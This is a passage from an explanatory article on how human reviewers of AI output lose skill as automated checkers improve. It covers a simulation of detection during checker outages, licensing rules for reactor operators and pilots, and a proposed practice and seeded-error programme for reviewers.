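Here b is how well people without special training can detect errors (0.25 in the simulation), K is the reviewers' skill, and G is the checker's contribution, which falls to zero during an outage. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of good outputs, they catch a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

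Skill fades, and people can rebuild it:

next period's K = qK + u,

where q is the share that survives and u is what practice and training add. In the simulation q is 0.85, so reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period. The organisation can add skill by leaving some routine work to people, which costs output, or by paying for training, which is cheaper in small amounts. It bears all the harm from missed errors, and it chooses the mix that minimises its total expected cost.

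A better checker lowers the return on reviewers' skill because extra evidence is worth less to someone who already has plenty. For reviewers with a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill would raise detection from 53% to 64% with a weak checker (G = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with a strong one (G = 16). If the checker were down, the same unit would raise detection from about 21% to 37%. But a working checker has only a 3% chance of being down in the next period, so an organisation that calculates soundly gives that benefit little weight and lets the skill fade.

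The simulation compares three organisations, each with a different checker, after a long spell without an outage.

| Checker | Reviewers' skill (K) | Errors caught while it works | At the start of an outage | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (G = 2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle (G = 6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best (G = 16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

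The organisation with the best checker does no routine practice and relies on a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation's reviewers miss 78.5% of errors, close to the 87.4% that people without special training would miss. They start rebuilding their skill at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

The best checker is still worth having, because over a long period that includes outages, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. But during outages alone, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. The long-run averages assume that errors are equally common at all times, whereas someone trying to slip a harmful change past the reviewers would wait for the start of an outage.

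Gan and Gan chose the numbers in their simulation for illustration rather than measuring them in a real organisation. The mechanism also requires the checker to substitute for skill. A checker that flags a suspicious passage without explaining it might make expertise more valuable, giving the organisation reason to keep more of it. To find out what happens in practice, Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing the teams without it.

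### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation that wants its reviewers to cope with an outage needs some spare skill when the outage begins, because new training takes time to have any effect. Suppose the detection target requires a skill of K\*, reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts with the outage first counts four periods later. The reviewers then have to make four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have. If they start with exactly K\*, they will have 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 of it in the next three rounds. To have enough in the fourth round, they must start with K\*/0.729, or about 1.372 times the requirement. In general, the starting skill must be at least

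K\* / q^(L − 1),

where L is the number of periods before new training counts. If training took eight periods, the reviewers would need about 2.1 times the requirement.

For example, catching 50% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of good outputs takes a d′ of 1.645, so K\* is 1.645² − 0.25 ≈ 2.46. The reserve is then 1.372 × 2.46 ≈ 3.37. Reviewers who start at 3.37 catch 60% of errors in the first round and 50% in the fourth. Those who start at 2.46 catch 50% in the first round and 41% in the fourth. The organisation can hold a smaller reserve if trainees are due to qualify during the outage, or if checking by hand keeps the reviewers' skill from fading.

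A detection floor, which requires reviewers to be able to catch at least 50% of errors whenever an outage begins, can have a fairly low cost. In the simulation, it adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807. That is still well below the 1.203 cost with the middle checker, so an organisation that upgraded from the middle checker to the best one could meet the floor and keep most of the savings.

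An organisation might not choose to keep its evaluators in practice, particularly if other people suffer from its errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm lets its detection at the start of an outage drop to 23%, instead of 50%. Customers or regulators who want a minimum detection rate would probably have to insist on one.

Reviewers can also catch more errors during an outage by being stricter. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the share of errors caught at the start of the outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6% in the organisation with the best checker, with no additional skill. But they would also hold up four times as many good outputs. A publisher could tolerate those delays for a week, but an emergency ward might not be able to.

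### The rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already make practice a condition of doing the job. *Conditions of licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licences active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming licensed duties.

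Because attendance does not prove competence, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires nuclear plant operators to take a written examination and an annual operating test. They must rehearse events that most of them will never face. Every year they practise for a loss of coolant or electrical power, and every two years for a failure of the nuclear instruments. They may do this on a simulator that behaves like their own plant. Those who do badly in evaluations can go into an accelerated retraining programme.

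The rule for airline pilots is simpler. Under *Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a required crew member must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aeroplane within the past 90 days, though those made in an approved simulator count. Recent practice seems to matter. In a study of 126 airline pilots cited by Gan and Gan, it predicted performance on a precise manual approach better than total flying experience did.

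Encouraging people to practise is not enough if nobody tracks how often they do it. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because manual handling errors had increased. Three years later, as Gan and Gan recount, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

### A programme for people who review AI

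An employer could adapt these rules for, say, a team that reviews AI-written software with the help of an automated scanner. Each reviewer might check 5% of the changes before seeing the scanner's report. The scanner would still examine those changes afterwards, so they would be checked at least as thoroughly as the rest, and reviewers would find out what they had missed. If a normal review takes 10 minutes and an unaided one takes 30, the average review time would rise by 10%, to 11 minutes.

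Real errors may be too rare to show whether the team still judges well. The manager can plant known errors, called seeded errors, among cases that somebody has already verified. In a review of AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest planting a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test, or a leak of test data into the training data. If each of the 20 reviewers judges 5 seeded errors and 20 clean cases a quarter, the team judges 100 errors and 400 clean cases, and the standard error of its d′ is about 0.16. The manager could then detect a serious decline, but not the loss from a single period without practice, which in the simulation would lower the middle organisation's d′ by about 0.12. To detect that loss, the manager would have to compare results over several quarters.

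Bainbridge foresaw that operators will stop trusting a computer if a manager deliberately makes it fail more often to keep them alert. Seeding errors carries the same risk, so reviewers should know that some errors are planted, and learn which ones as soon as they have given their verdict. The planted errors must also stay in copies so that none can reach the real product.

Once a year, each reviewer could take a longer test without the scanner. Results from assisted work can't replace this test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that in an experiment with logic puzzles, people's performance while using AI consistently overstated how well they did later without it. The test should include unfamiliar kinds of code, because the scanner may fail when the work changes to something it can't handle.

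The manager could also test the scanner alone and the reviewers using the scanner. Suppose the scanner alone has a d′² of 6.25 and the reviewers alone have 2.71, like those in the middle organisation in the simulation. If their evidence is independent and the reviewers use it well, the two together should reach 8.96. If they reach only 6.25, the reviewers add nothing to the scanner. They may be deferring to it, or noticing only errors that it also finds.

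A reviewer who fails the test, or returns after months away, could work alongside a qualified colleague before reviewing alone again, as reactor operators do. The law requires returning operators to work 40 hours under supervision, but Gan and Gan would base the minimum amount of practice on the detection target. If reviewers who make 20 unaided checks a quarter stay above the target and those who make 10 drop below it, the quota should be closer to 20.

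Newcomers need more unaided work than experienced reviewers because they are still building the skill. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use agents for a task from the start may never develop the basic skills they would need to step in. A trainee could spend the first months finding and fixing errors unaided, using AI only for explanations. The employer would also learn how long it takes to train a competent reviewer, which is the L in the reserve formula. An employer that stops hiring trainees because AI does their work will save money at first, but will have nobody to replace its experienced reviewers when they retire.

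### When practice is the wrong safeguard

Practice can preserve only the skill that people already have. If fully trained reviewers catch only 20% of a new AI system's subtle errors, a perfect practice programme would keep them at 20%. In the extreme case, a company uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the task. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" in this situation, because staff have no basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

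An employer should therefore find out how well its best-trained people do before paying to keep everyone in practice. If they fall far short of the target, the employer would do better to have people practise something they can still judge. For example, mathematicians who can't follow an AI's proof can still practise checking whether the formal statement means what they intended. High targets also require much more skill. In the simulation, catching 99% of errors during an outage, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would take 6.3 times the skill of the middle organisation. Where a single missed error could be disastrous, human reserves can be only a small part of the protection.

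Seeded errors cover only the kinds that managers can think of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies, and a trainer can at least use faults that the trainees don't know about. If reviewers practise on five kinds of error and the annual test adds three more, the results will show whether they have learned to look for errors of any kind or only memorised a list. A reviewer who catches 70% of the familiar errors and 20% of the new ones has mostly memorised the list. An attacker who knew what the programme covered could still choose a kind of error it left out.

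A second automated checker may protect an organisation more cheaply than maintaining human skill. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker catches only 21.5% of errors when that checker fails. If it kept the weakest of the three checkers as a spare, it would catch about 53% straight away, enough to meet the 50% floor without more training. But the spare might fail along with the main checker if both run on the same company's servers. Its errors also have to be reasonably independent of the reviewers' errors. Gan and Gan give the counterexample of a reviewer and a second model that rely on the same incorrect reference material.

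The simplest response to an outage is often to wait. A bank can usually postpone a routine software update until its scanner is working again, so it doesn't need people in reserve for that task. Other work can't stop, as Bainbridge pointed out with the example of an aircraft in the air. A hospital can't postpone every diagnosis, and a company under attack may need to install a security fix the same day. Keeping people in practice is most valuable for this kind of work, provided they are good enough at it to help.

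Waiting or switching to a spare also depends on someone noticing that the checker has failed. A scanner that doesn't recognise the newest kind of code may keep reporting no problems. The team's unaided checks can reveal this. If reviewers find real errors in 12 changes and the scanner passes 9 of them, something is probably wrong with the scanner. A team that only read the scanner's reports might not find out until customers complained.
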